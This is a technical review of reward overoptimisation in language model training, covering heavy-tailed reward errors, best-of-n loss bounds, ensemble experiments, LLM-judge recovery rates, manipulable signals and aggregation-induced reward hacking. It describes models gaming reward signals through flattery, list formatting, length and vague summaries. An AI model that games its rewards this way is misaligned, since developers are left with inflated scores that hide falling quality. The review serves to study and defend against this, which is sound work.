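Kwa and colleagues prove that keeping the KL divergence from the starting model small can fail to limit the average score if the score is heavy-tailed on that model's outputs. Suppose scores follow the power law P(S > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1. Moving one-thousandth of the probability to outputs scoring above 1,000 raises the average score by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. Moving one-millionth to outputs scoring above a million gives the same increase with a KL divergence of 0.00003. For a normal score with a variance of 1, an increase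 of 1.5 requires a KL divergence of at least 1.125.

Repeating this construction further out in the tail can give any average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence. Nearly all the outputs stay the same, so if quality is light-tailed, average quality barely changes. The proof doesn't require error and quality to be independent, but it shows only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to let the KL divergence grow than to produce them.

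"Catastrophic Goodhart" also tests two open reward models for heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found one that scored about 1.9 points above average, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. Changing Llama to produce it 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13 from the original model. This is reassuring about these two small models, but a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed error, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

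### When errors depend on quality

The result that light-tailed errors are harmless assumes that errors are independent of true quality, which is unlikely for training signals. A persuasive wrong answer, for instance, may get a larger error than a correct one because its persuasiveness hides more flaws. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why overoptimisation occurred in experiments even though the reward models looked light-tailed.

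They give a simple counterexample in which quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 for outputs with quality between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The score is unbiased and its error is light-tailed at every level of quality.

If all outputs had independent errors with a variance of 4, those scoring t would have an average quality of t/5, which rises without limit as t increases. Removing the errors on the best and worst outputs stops average quality from rising, even though it makes those outputs' scores more accurate. An excellent output can then reach a high score only through its quality, while an ordinary one can still get there with a large error. For example, to score at least 10, an excellent output needs a quality of at least 10, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. An output with quality 1 needs an error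 of at least 9, which has a probability of about 1 in 300,000.

Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of average quality in this example, but it should be 1. At high thresholds, nearly all the selected outputs have quality between −1 and 1, and those near 1 need the smallest errors to be selected. Their conclusion still holds because average quality stays bounded with either limit.

Quality can also fall when all the scores are normal. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions whose answers are either correct or wrong. Correct answers have a higher average score, μ_c > μ_w, but wrong ones have a larger standard deviation, σ_w > σ_c. Best-of-n helps at first and then increasingly picks wrong answers. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

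$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With a gap of 1 between the averages and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. The formula is approximate, and coarse for small n, but it shows that a modest change in spread can change n* greatly. A developer who checked only that correct answers score higher on average would miss the difference in spread.

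Dependence isn't always this damaging. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse quality and error that are jointly normal, with any covariance between them. For a high threshold m,

$$E[Q\mid S>m]\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Cov}(Q,e)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,e)}\,m.$$

The assumption that quality has a larger variance than the error guarantees a positive slope when predicting quality from the score. Without it, the slope can be negative. If quality has a variance of 1, the error a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of score predicts a fall of 0.25 in quality. A developer with expert labels could see the problem here before optimising, because the score would already correlate negatively with quality.

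Majka and El-Mhamdi call the outcome *benign* if quality keeps rising toward its maximum even as its correlation with the score disappears among the selected outputs. The outcome is *weak* if quality remains below its maximum, and *strong* if quality falls to its minimum. In their example of a strong outcome, quality is never below 0 and averages 1, while the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest for the worst outputs. With one choice of parameters, outputs scoring above 20 have an average quality of 0.0025.

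In that example, a lighter error tail makes quality fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse example, in which quality falls without limit even though the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies, so checking the mean and variance at each level would not reveal the problem.

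*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from such results that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, because they can't write down the true goal or the tail of the error. It regards the strong outcome as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and calls for a limit on optimisation. The claim that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance is convincing. The claim about the default is less secure, because the theorems show what follows from particular distributions, not how common those distributions are. Developers can also collect expert labels as they optimise, which may reveal a fall in quality after it begins, even if they couldn't predict where it would start.

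### A limit on the loss from best-of-n

For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab bound how much worse the chosen output can be than the best one available. Let W be the output with the highest aggregate score, B the one with the highest quality, and z the error in the aggregate score. Since W won,

$$Q_W+z_W\ge Q_B+z_B,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q_B-Q_W\le z_W-z_B\le z_{\max}-z_{\min}.$$

The loss can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the n outputs. For normal errors with variance v, the expected largest error is at most √(2v log n), where log is the natural logarithm. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the corresponding result for standard normal variables and notes that the expected maximum approaches √(2 log n) as n grows. Applying the limit at both ends gives

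$$E[Q_B-Q_W]\le 2\sqrt{2v\log n}.$$

Here v is the *projected error variance*, the variance of the weighted combination of the errors. For a plain mean, it is the variance of ē.

The bound grows slowly with n. Going from 10 draws to 1,000 multiplies it by only 1.73. Shared errors can increase it by about as much. In the earlier comparison of two four-judge panels, sharing 60% of the error variance raised v from 0.25 to 0.70, which multiplies the bound by 1.67, about the same as going from 10 draws to 630.

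The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound. For the three independent signals, v is 1/3, and with 100 draws the bound is 3.5 while the expected loss is 0.34. The average loss was similarly small in Afrin and Shihab's simulations, never exceeding 11.6% of the bound in 120 settings. The bound also doesn't guarantee that selection helps. With v = 1/3, it is larger than the expected quality of the best output, so it can't rule out a selected output that is worse than average.

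The bound assumes that the aggregate error is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The signals must also be on a common scale, with constant weights and offsets that are the same for every answer to a given prompt. The errors may depend on quality and on the errors on other outputs, so the bound also covers the counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, where quality stops rising while the loss relative to the best output keeps growing.

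Heavy tails remove this protection. With the power law P(e > x) = x⁻³, the largest error is typically around 10 among 1,000 outputs and around 100 among a million. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a different bound, which grows with the reward model's largest error on any output, so it is of little use if a few outputs have enormous errors.

Afrin and Shihab extend their result to searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The extension still requires each new output's error to have a mean of zero and tails within the same limit, given everything the search has found. Training on the aggregate score can violate this condition because it makes outputs with positive errors more likely. If it does, a value of v measured on the reference distribution no longer limits the loss, and Afrin and Shihab don't claim it does.

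## What happened when combined scores were optimised

In theory, quality can keep rising, stall or fall as a developer pushes a score higher, depending on how the score's errors behave. Testing this on real reward models and judges requires comparing the optimised score with true quality on far more answers than people could label cheaply. Most researchers have therefore used a larger model's score in place of true quality, which makes the experiments affordable but limits what can be concluded from them. The experiments below all use proxies for a single quality, because training on several different goals at once raises other problems.

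### One reward model against a "gold" one

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that later researchers copied. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as true quality. They used this *gold* model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and optimised a language model's answers against one proxy at a time.

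As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the change in gold score is roughly

$$d(\alpha-\beta d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d(\alpha-\beta\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

A larger α means optimisation helps more, and a larger β means the benefit runs out sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

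Best-of-n loses its gains slowly as n increases, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gold score peaked at 150 draws, then under the formula it would return to its starting level at about 25 million draws. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, since each update builds on the one before.

Larger proxies and more labels led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve it at any given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

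Ordinary selection of lucky errors can't fully explain the fall in the gold score, because the score would never have started to fall if the errors had been normal and independent.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced the single proxy with an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that score the same answer. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. The team compared three rules for combining the scores:

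- the mean
- the minimum, also called worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the members' scores, which penalises disagreement

Suppose one answer gets scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 because a single member has a flaw, while a second answer gets 2.5 from every member. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5. The second has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 2, and the higher penalised mean with λ = 0.5, 2.5 to 1. But if all five members have the same flaw and give the first answer a 7, it scores higher under every rule.

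Coste and colleagues optimised a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against proxies with up to 1.3 billion. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. In some runs, they reversed a random 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, ensembles of proxies with 44 million parameters raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy, and by 70–75% when the labels were noisy. Optimising the ensemble's minimum or penalised mean caused no overoptimisation, but optimising its plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

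Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a penalty on drift, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. A small drift penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which kept the gold score considerably lower.

The penalty on disagreement may have helped by discouraging answers that only some members overrated. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean, as one would expect if it had found such answers, but only about 20% with the penalty.

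### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the mistakes in their data didn't favour particular styles of answer the way human raters' mistakes often do. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human preferences and found that ensembles helped but had no effect on some failures.

They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. From these they compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a *pretrain ensemble*, each member started from a different pretrained copy. In a *finetune ensemble*, all members started from the same copy and differed only in their fine-tuning.

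At the largest size, the 25 reward models had similar accuracy at predicting human preferences between summaries on held-out data, with an average of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement between reward models.

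For best-of-n, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the selected summary beat one from the unoptimised model, as judged by a still larger T5 reward model. The win rate was 85.3% for the average single reward model, 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble, with both ensembles using the mean score. The choice of rule for combining scores mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

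Using the minimum also required a change to reward-model training. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so each member may add a different constant to its scores for a prompt. These constants don't affect which answer has the highest mean, but they can change which member gives the lowest score. The team therefore added a term to the training objective that pulls the scores of each pair toward zero.

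Under reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the optimised score was still rising. This happened most often with single reward models, but also in many cases with finetune ensembles. It happened with pretrain ensembles only when the members were the smallest reward models.

Even the pretrain ensembles shared some failures. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original text. When the reward was for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, probably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Ensembles helped little on that task.

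The reward models in the ensemble agreed even when they were wrong, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

Later work has reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with one model that had three output layers, or *heads*. Each of these models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Reinforcement learning against a single ordinary reward model again made the gold score rise and then fall. The two ensembles did better and reached similar gold scores.

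*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other versions that need less computation, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. It also cites a comparison in which members with their own small sets of added parameters resisted overoptimisation better than members that differed only in their heads. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that earlier work on both added parameters and parameter averaging had used only models with the same pretraining. Judging by their results, such members probably share more errors than members pretrained separately.

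### Six rules on the same answers

Afrin and Shihab compared six rules under equal conditions. A small language model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems. Five judges scored the answers, and the correct final answer to each problem was known. Afrin and Shihab formed all 31 possible panels of judges to separate the effect of panel size from that of the judges' identities. They fitted the rules that needed fitting on 120 problems and tested every rule on another 120.

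The table gives results for all five judges and all 32 answers. Covariance weighting uses the non-negative weights that minimise the estimated variance of the combined error.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected (of 120) | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 | 3–13% |
| CARE | 11 | 4–14% |
| Plain mean | 12 | 5–16% |
| Minimum | 13 | 6–17% |
| Mean with a disagreement penalty | 13 | 6–17% |
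| Covariance weighting | 13 | 6–17% |

No rule reliably beat the plain mean, and the three that scored higher did so by only one problem. This is weak evidence that the rules are equally good, because the generator was so poor. Only 3% of its answers were correct, and it produced no correct answer for 76 of the 120 test problems. The interval for the weighted rules' advantage over the mean runs from −1.7 to +4.2 percentage points, which doesn't rule out a two-fifths improvement on the mean's 10%. The audit also covers only one task, and a developer with a stronger generator could get a different ranking.

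The comparison between panels and single judges was clearer. The mean of all five judges' scores selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also reduced score inflation, the amount by which a winning answer's score overstates its quality, by 0.107 on the audit's scale. The judge that did best on separate labelled problems selected a correct answer on 7.5% of the test problems, barely more than the average judge's rate of about 7.2%. Its winning scores were also more inflated than the mean's.

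An earlier audit by Afrin and Shihab also found that inflation fell more than selection improved. It used two small generators and treated a separate reward model's score as true quality. Using four judges instead of one cut inflation by 33% with one generator and 46% with the other, but cut the loss in quality relative to the best available answer by only 10% and 16%. Averaging can reduce inflation in the winning score without changing which answer wins. The audit tested only one panel of four judges, so some of the change may come from the particular judges in it.

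Afrin and Shihab also trained a small model on preferences labelled by the mean of their judges' scores. They varied which prompts they labelled but kept the rule for combining scores fixed, and three training runs were too few to show whether the choice of prompts made a difference.

### Agreement across prompts and choice within a prompt

A developer might choose which judges to trust, or how to weight them, by correlating their scores with reference labels over a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, with four answers per prompt. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100.

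The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many developers would consider acceptable. To measure how useful they were for selection, Landesberg calculated the *recovery rate*:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice}-\text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best answer}-\text{quality of a random choice}}$$

The judge recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain. It chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice among four.

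Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts lead to good answers from every model and others to bad ones, and a judge can notice this without being able to tell which answer to a given prompt is best. In this dataset, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels lay between prompts. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation between scores and labels was only 0.27. The contribution of these within-prompt differences to the overall correlation is

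$$\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\times0.27\approx0.06.$$

The other 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had better answers, which is no use for choosing between answers to the same prompt.

Landesberg tested single judges, but the problem also affects a panel. In a factor model fitted to all the scores, a signal could have a high loading because it tracks how easy the prompts are. A developer who plans to use the scores for best-of-n should subtract each prompt's average from every signal before estimating the loadings. The same probably applies to reinforcement learning that compares answers to the same prompt, though Landesberg didn't test training.

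Five other judges showed the same gap on a sample of about 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Calibration, which rescaled the scores without changing their order, raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged. Easy comparisons also made the judge look better than it was. When Landesberg included a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though it was no better at telling the similar answers apart.

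Part of the difficulty was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so about two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. When Landesberg instead asked GPT-5 which of two answers was better, recovery on a set of 7,000 pairs rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in small tests with four answers to each prompt, comparing every pair recovered less than scoring each answer separately (12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts). GPT-5's results in the small test were very different from its results in the main test, which suggests that recovery depends heavily on the prompts, the candidate answers and the reference labels.

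In Afrin and Shihab's audit, the plain mean of their five judges recovered a similar share of the possible gain, about a fifth, assuming random choice would be right on about 3% of the test problems.

### When "true" quality is another model's score

In the gold-model experiments, quality means whatever the gold model rewards. Suppose its score is G = Q + g, where g is its own error, such as a liking for flattery. A proxy trained on its labels will tend to learn the same liking, so the proxy's score is roughly

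$$P=Q+g+e.$$

The experiment can detect only e, the difference between the two scores. Suppose further training lowers true quality by 0.5 and raises flattery by 1. The gold score then rises by 0.5, and the experiment records an improvement.

A fall in the gold score is therefore fairly strong evidence of harm, because the answers have become worse even by a standard that shares many of the proxy's biases. A rise is much weaker evidence of improvement. True quality probably peaks earlier than the gold score does, so curves like those of Gao and colleagues aren't a reliable way to decide how much optimisation is safe.

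The design also favours ensembles because the errors of proxies trained on gold labels can differ between members. Those errors arise mainly because the proxies are small, have limited data or learn from randomly reversed labels. With human labels, a bias shared by many raters can affect every member. This difference may explain much of why Coste and colleagues' results differ from those of Eisenstein and colleagues, although the two teams also used different models and tasks.

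Eisenstein and colleagues tested how the choice of evaluator affected their results. They had measured quality with a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so they repeated the evaluation with PaLM-2, a language model that had not seen those preferences. In the PaLM-2 evaluation, reinforcement learning reduced the win rate more often as the model moved away from its starting point. The T5 evaluator had missed some of the damage because it reflected the same preferences as the training signal, much as OpenAI's A/B test did with the GPT-4o update. PaLM-2 may also share biases with the reward models, so its evaluation could still be too favourable.

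Errors in the reference labels can also make a judge look worse than it is. Landesberg acknowledges that the labels in the main test are proxies for quality. If half of their variance within a prompt were random noise and everything were normally distributed, a judge that always picked the truly best answer would have a recovery rate of only 71%, because noise would partly determine which answer had the highest label. Such noise would mean that the 21.0% understates GPT-5's ability, but errors shared by the judge and the labels would inflate the figure.

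The choice of reference model can also change the apparent loss. On open-ended prompts, Afrin and Shihab estimated how far the selected answers fell short of the best ones, and got 4.0 with one reward model as the reference and 7.3 with another. Differences in the two models' scales may explain part of this gap.

Exact answers, where they exist, avoid these problems. On 512 mathematics problems with known answers, Landesberg found a recovery rate of 30%, so weak selection isn't only a result of noisy labels. But such a test is useful only if the generator sometimes succeeds. Afrin and Shihab also tried programming problems, where the model they used passed none of the test suites, so no rule could select a correct program.

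## Choosing a combination rule that will be optimised

The weights λ/ψ, loading divided by error variance, suit existing outputs, but training on the combined score changes those outputs. A model can raise some signals much more easily than others without writing better answers. A signal's weight in a training target should therefore also depend on this ease, called its *manipulability*.

### Why an accurate signal can deserve less weight

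Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse cases like a search engine that judges websites by their text. Owners who understand the ranking rule adjust their text, and they adjust it more when the rule gives the text more weight. With Q for true quality, a site's signal becomes

$$S = Q + \beta g.$$

Here β is the weight on the signal, and g is how strongly a site responds to that weight. Similarly, a heavier weight on a signal during language model training strengthens the features that inflate that signal.

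The harm comes from variation in g, because the search engine could subtract a constant g and lose nothing. A request for personal advice, for example, gives more opportunity for flattery than an arithmetic question, so a high score could result from a good answer or just from a prompt that is easy to answer with flattery.

Suppose Q and g are independent, each with a variance of 1. If the estimate of quality is βS, corrected so that it is right on average, its mean squared error is

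$$(1-\beta)^2+\beta^4.$$

The first term is the error from responding too little to real quality, and the second is the error from inflation. A weight of 1 would be perfect if nobody responded to it, but once people do, the error is 1, no better than ignoring the signal. A designer who keeps refitting the weight to new data eventually settles at 0.68, where the error is 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

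At that best weight, a regression on the current data would recommend raising it to 0.74. The designer has to keep the weight low anyway, because raising it would make the data less informative. Frankel and Kartik explain that going below 0.68 helps because the fit is at its best at 0.68, so a small reduction hardly worsens it but does reduce inflation.

The advice can reverse when the worst outputs get most of the inflation. Mild inflation of this kind narrows the gap between good and bad outputs, and a weight above 1 may then be best because it restores the gap.

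### A case with two signals

Take a reward model A with an error variance of 0.25 and a panel of fact-checkers B with an error variance of 1. Both have a loading of 1, quality has a variance of 1, and the errors are independent. Training can inflate A but not B, and the strength of A's response varies between outputs with a variance of 4. The mean squared error is then

$$(1-w_A-w_B)^2+0.25\,w_A^2+w_B^2+4\,w_A^4.$$

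| Choice of weights | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error on existing outputs | Error after the model responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for existing outputs | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Refitted until stable | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Best after the model responds | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| B alone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The more accurate signal loses about half its weight, but it is still worth using because dropping it would raise the error to 0.50. Refitting eventually gets most of the benefit, but the weight on A swings from 0.67 to 0.20, then to 0.55 and 0.25, before slowly approaching 0.38.

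Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, finds the same pattern for scores that combine several features. The best linear score gives some features less weight to discourage manipulation and gives others more to keep the score right on average. When the features' errors are uncorrelated, the reduction is larger for features that people vary more in their ability to manipulate, and for more informative features, which a developer would otherwise rely on most.

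In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) simulated a score with three signals, choosing the numbers to show how ordinary regression can fail. Allowing for manipulation cut the weight on the most predictive signal from 3.04 to 0.50. The squared error under manipulation fell from 3,961 to 1.9, while the error without manipulation rose from 0.27 to 9.2. Even with badly wrong estimates of how hard each signal was to manipulate, the error was only 10.8. When the score was repeatedly refitted on the latest data alone, the main weight kept alternating between high and low.

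They also tested the method on 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded participants' phone use and paid them if it looked like that of, say, a high earner. When participants knew the scoring rule, standard rules lost about 23% of their predictive performance and the adjusted rules about 8%.

### When manipulability drops out

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reaches the opposite conclusion using a different model. Two producers compete for one user's attention on a platform that ranks their items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours, such as clicks and likes. For the user, the best weight on each behaviour is proportional to its *value-faithfulness* divided by the variance of its prediction. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to show the behaviour toward the better item.

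Manipulability doesn't appear in this formula because both producers face the same costs and so put the same effort into clickbait. This leaves the ranking unchanged, and only the producers lose, because their effort is wasted. Similarly, the answers a developer ranks for a single prompt could all contain the same amount of flattery, in which case the flattery wouldn't affect which one wins.

But the paper notes that the result would not hold if effort could also improve the items, and in training, effort can improve them. A model can change by writing better answers or by flattering more, and when training limits how far it can drift from the starting model, more of one change leaves less room for the other.

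A simple calculation shows what this does to the weights. Suppose raising quality by q uses q²/2 units of drift, while inflating signal j by g_j uses a_j g_j²/2 units, so a_j is large for a signal that is hard to inflate. A model that maximises the weighted sum of signals minus its drift will choose

$$q=\sum_j w_j\lambda_j,\qquad g_j=\frac{w_j}{a_j}.$$

For a given total drift, quality rises most when each signal's weight is proportional to a_jλ_j, its loading multiplied by how hard it is to inflate. Random error doesn't matter here because it averages out over many updates.

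If training can inflate signal B as well as signal A, the best weights depend on how much drift each change takes. When inflating B takes four times as much drift as inflating A by the same amount, and as much as improving quality, A should get a quarter of B's weight. The best weights for existing outputs give A four times B's weight. Only 28% of the drift then goes into improving quality, compared with 56% under the weights that favour B, which therefore produce about 41% more improvement for the same drift. Drift in real training doesn't follow such neat curves, but the calculation shows why equal inflation can still be harmful when it leaves rankings unchanged.

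*Choosing the Right Weights* also applied its formula to about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. It treated a "love" reaction as a sign of full value and valued the other reactions by their correlation with it. Weights that allowed for prediction noise delivered more value by this measure, and less misinformation, than the weights Facebook had used, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. This tested only the allowance for noise, not resistance to manipulation, because the posts already existed and couldn't change in response to the new weights.

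### Measuring how easily a signal moves

Björkegren and colleagues measured manipulability by paying people to change one behaviour at a time. Participants changed their outgoing calls and texts more readily than incoming ones, and texts more readily than calls. Simple measures, such as average call length, were easier to change than the variation in call length.

A developer could do much the same by training briefly against each signal alone and asking experts to rate the quality of outputs from before and after. If a signal rises by two standard deviations while rated quality rises by only 0.1, the signal is easy to inflate. Before paying for any runs, the developer could try *pre-gaming*, Manheim's term in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) for imagining how people might game a measure before adopting it. Neither exercise finds every flaw, because a longer run may reach outputs that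 the short one never produced.

### How the rules differ

Weighting is only one way to combine signals. The alternatives can usefully be compared by how much the combined score changes when one signal rises by a point, because training pushes the model toward changes that raise the score.

Under a weighted mean, each extra point on a signal adds that signal's weight to the combined score, however high the signal already is and whatever the other signals' values. A weighted mean uses all the signals and averages out independent errors. It fails when training can keep raising one signal without improving the answer. With five equally weighted signals, a false rise of 10 points in one counts for twice as much as a real improvement of one point in all five.

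A median limits the influence of any one signal. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) shows that panel members can gain by misreporting their judgments under averaging but not under the median. For instance, a rater who is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. This protects against dishonest raters, but a model that learns to flatter most of an honest panel will still raise the median.

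If the combined score is the minimum of the signals, inflating any signal other than the lowest does not raise it. However, the minimum discards most of the evidence. For three independent signals with a reliability of 0.50 each, the minimum has a reliability of 0.64 and the mean has 0.75. A single mistakenly low mark is also enough to give a good answer a low score. The signals also need a common scale, as in the ensemble experiments.

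Subtracting λ times the variance of J signals from their mean is a gentler version of the same idea. (This λ is the size of the penalty, not a loading.) Raising signal j slightly then changes the score at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{J}\bigl(1-2\lambda\,(S_j-\bar S)\bigr).$$

With λ = 0.5, a signal stops adding to the score once it is one point above the mean, and raising it further lowers the score. This discourages outputs that exploit a flaw in one or two signals. It also penalises good answers on which the signals differ for a legitimate reason, such as an unusual proof that only one judge can follow. Subtracting the linear measurement model's standard error instead would not change any ranking, because that error is the same for every output.

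Neither the minimum nor the disagreement penalty protects against an error that all the signals share. If flattery raises every signal by c points, then the mean, the median, the minimum and the penalised mean all satisfy

$$f(S_1+c,\dots,S_J+c)=f(S_1,\dots,S_J)+c.$$

The flattery earns its full c points, however large λ is.

Threshold constraints limit how far a signal can influence training. The simplest version caps a signal's contribution at a threshold. This guards against training that pushes the signal into a range where it no longer tracks quality, and a developer can use expert labels to find where that range begins. However, the cap also means that real improvements above the threshold aren't rewarded, and it doesn't help if a model can easily inflate the signal below the threshold.

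Another version maximises a primary signal S_P while requiring the average of a secondary signal S_A to reach a level τ. A common way to do this trains on

$$S_P+\mu\,(S_A-\tau),$$

where the multiplier μ rises while the secondary signal is below τ and falls once it is above. While μ is positive, this works like a weighted sum whose weights change, so it has the same weakness to cheap inflation.

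A *gate* gives credit for secondary signals only when a primary one is satisfied. This prevents a model from making up for failing the primary signal by doing well on easier ones. If every answer to a hard prompt fails the primary signal, though, the developer learns nothing about which answer was closest. The gate also does not correct errors in the primary signal.

### Correctness and brevity

The clearest tests of gating combine different goals, such as correctness and brevity, so they are evidence about how to aggregate goals, not how to measure a single quality.

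*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the secondary goal is easier to reach, by comparing two ways of answering. The "short guess" is always brief and is correct with probability η. The "careful solution" is both correct and brief with probability η, and when it is not, it is correct but long with probability ρ. If η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the careful solution is correct 91% of the time and the short guess 10%.

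| Outcome | Average of the two rewards | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the plain average, the guess earns 0.55 and the careful solution 0.505. The guess wins because its easy reward is certain, while the careful solution sometimes fails to earn its hard one. For any *symmetric* rule f, meaning one that treats the two rewards alike, the guess leads by

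$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\bigl(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\bigr).$$

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and the rule rewards success on one goal alone. *GRPO* is a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an idealised version of GRPO converges on the guess, even if the model starts with a strong preference for careful solutions.

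This is harmful only if the developer gives correctness more weight than the rule does. A developer who valued the two equally should prefer the guess. If the true goal has weights of w_P on correctness and w_A on brevity, the guess is worse only if ρw_P exceeds w_A. Such cases are called *aggregation-induced reward hacking*. The combined reward rises while performance on the true goal falls, because of how the developer combined rewards that were each reasonable.

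With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the careful solution now gets a reward of 0.83 and the guess 0.19. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If all eight answers to a hard prompt are wrong and two are short, each short answer gets a standardised score of 1.73 whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 0.5. The small weight therefore has no effect on the prompts where the model most needs to learn correctness.

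Li and colleagues' remedy, *Trust-Anchored Gating*, uses the reward

$$R=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda},$$

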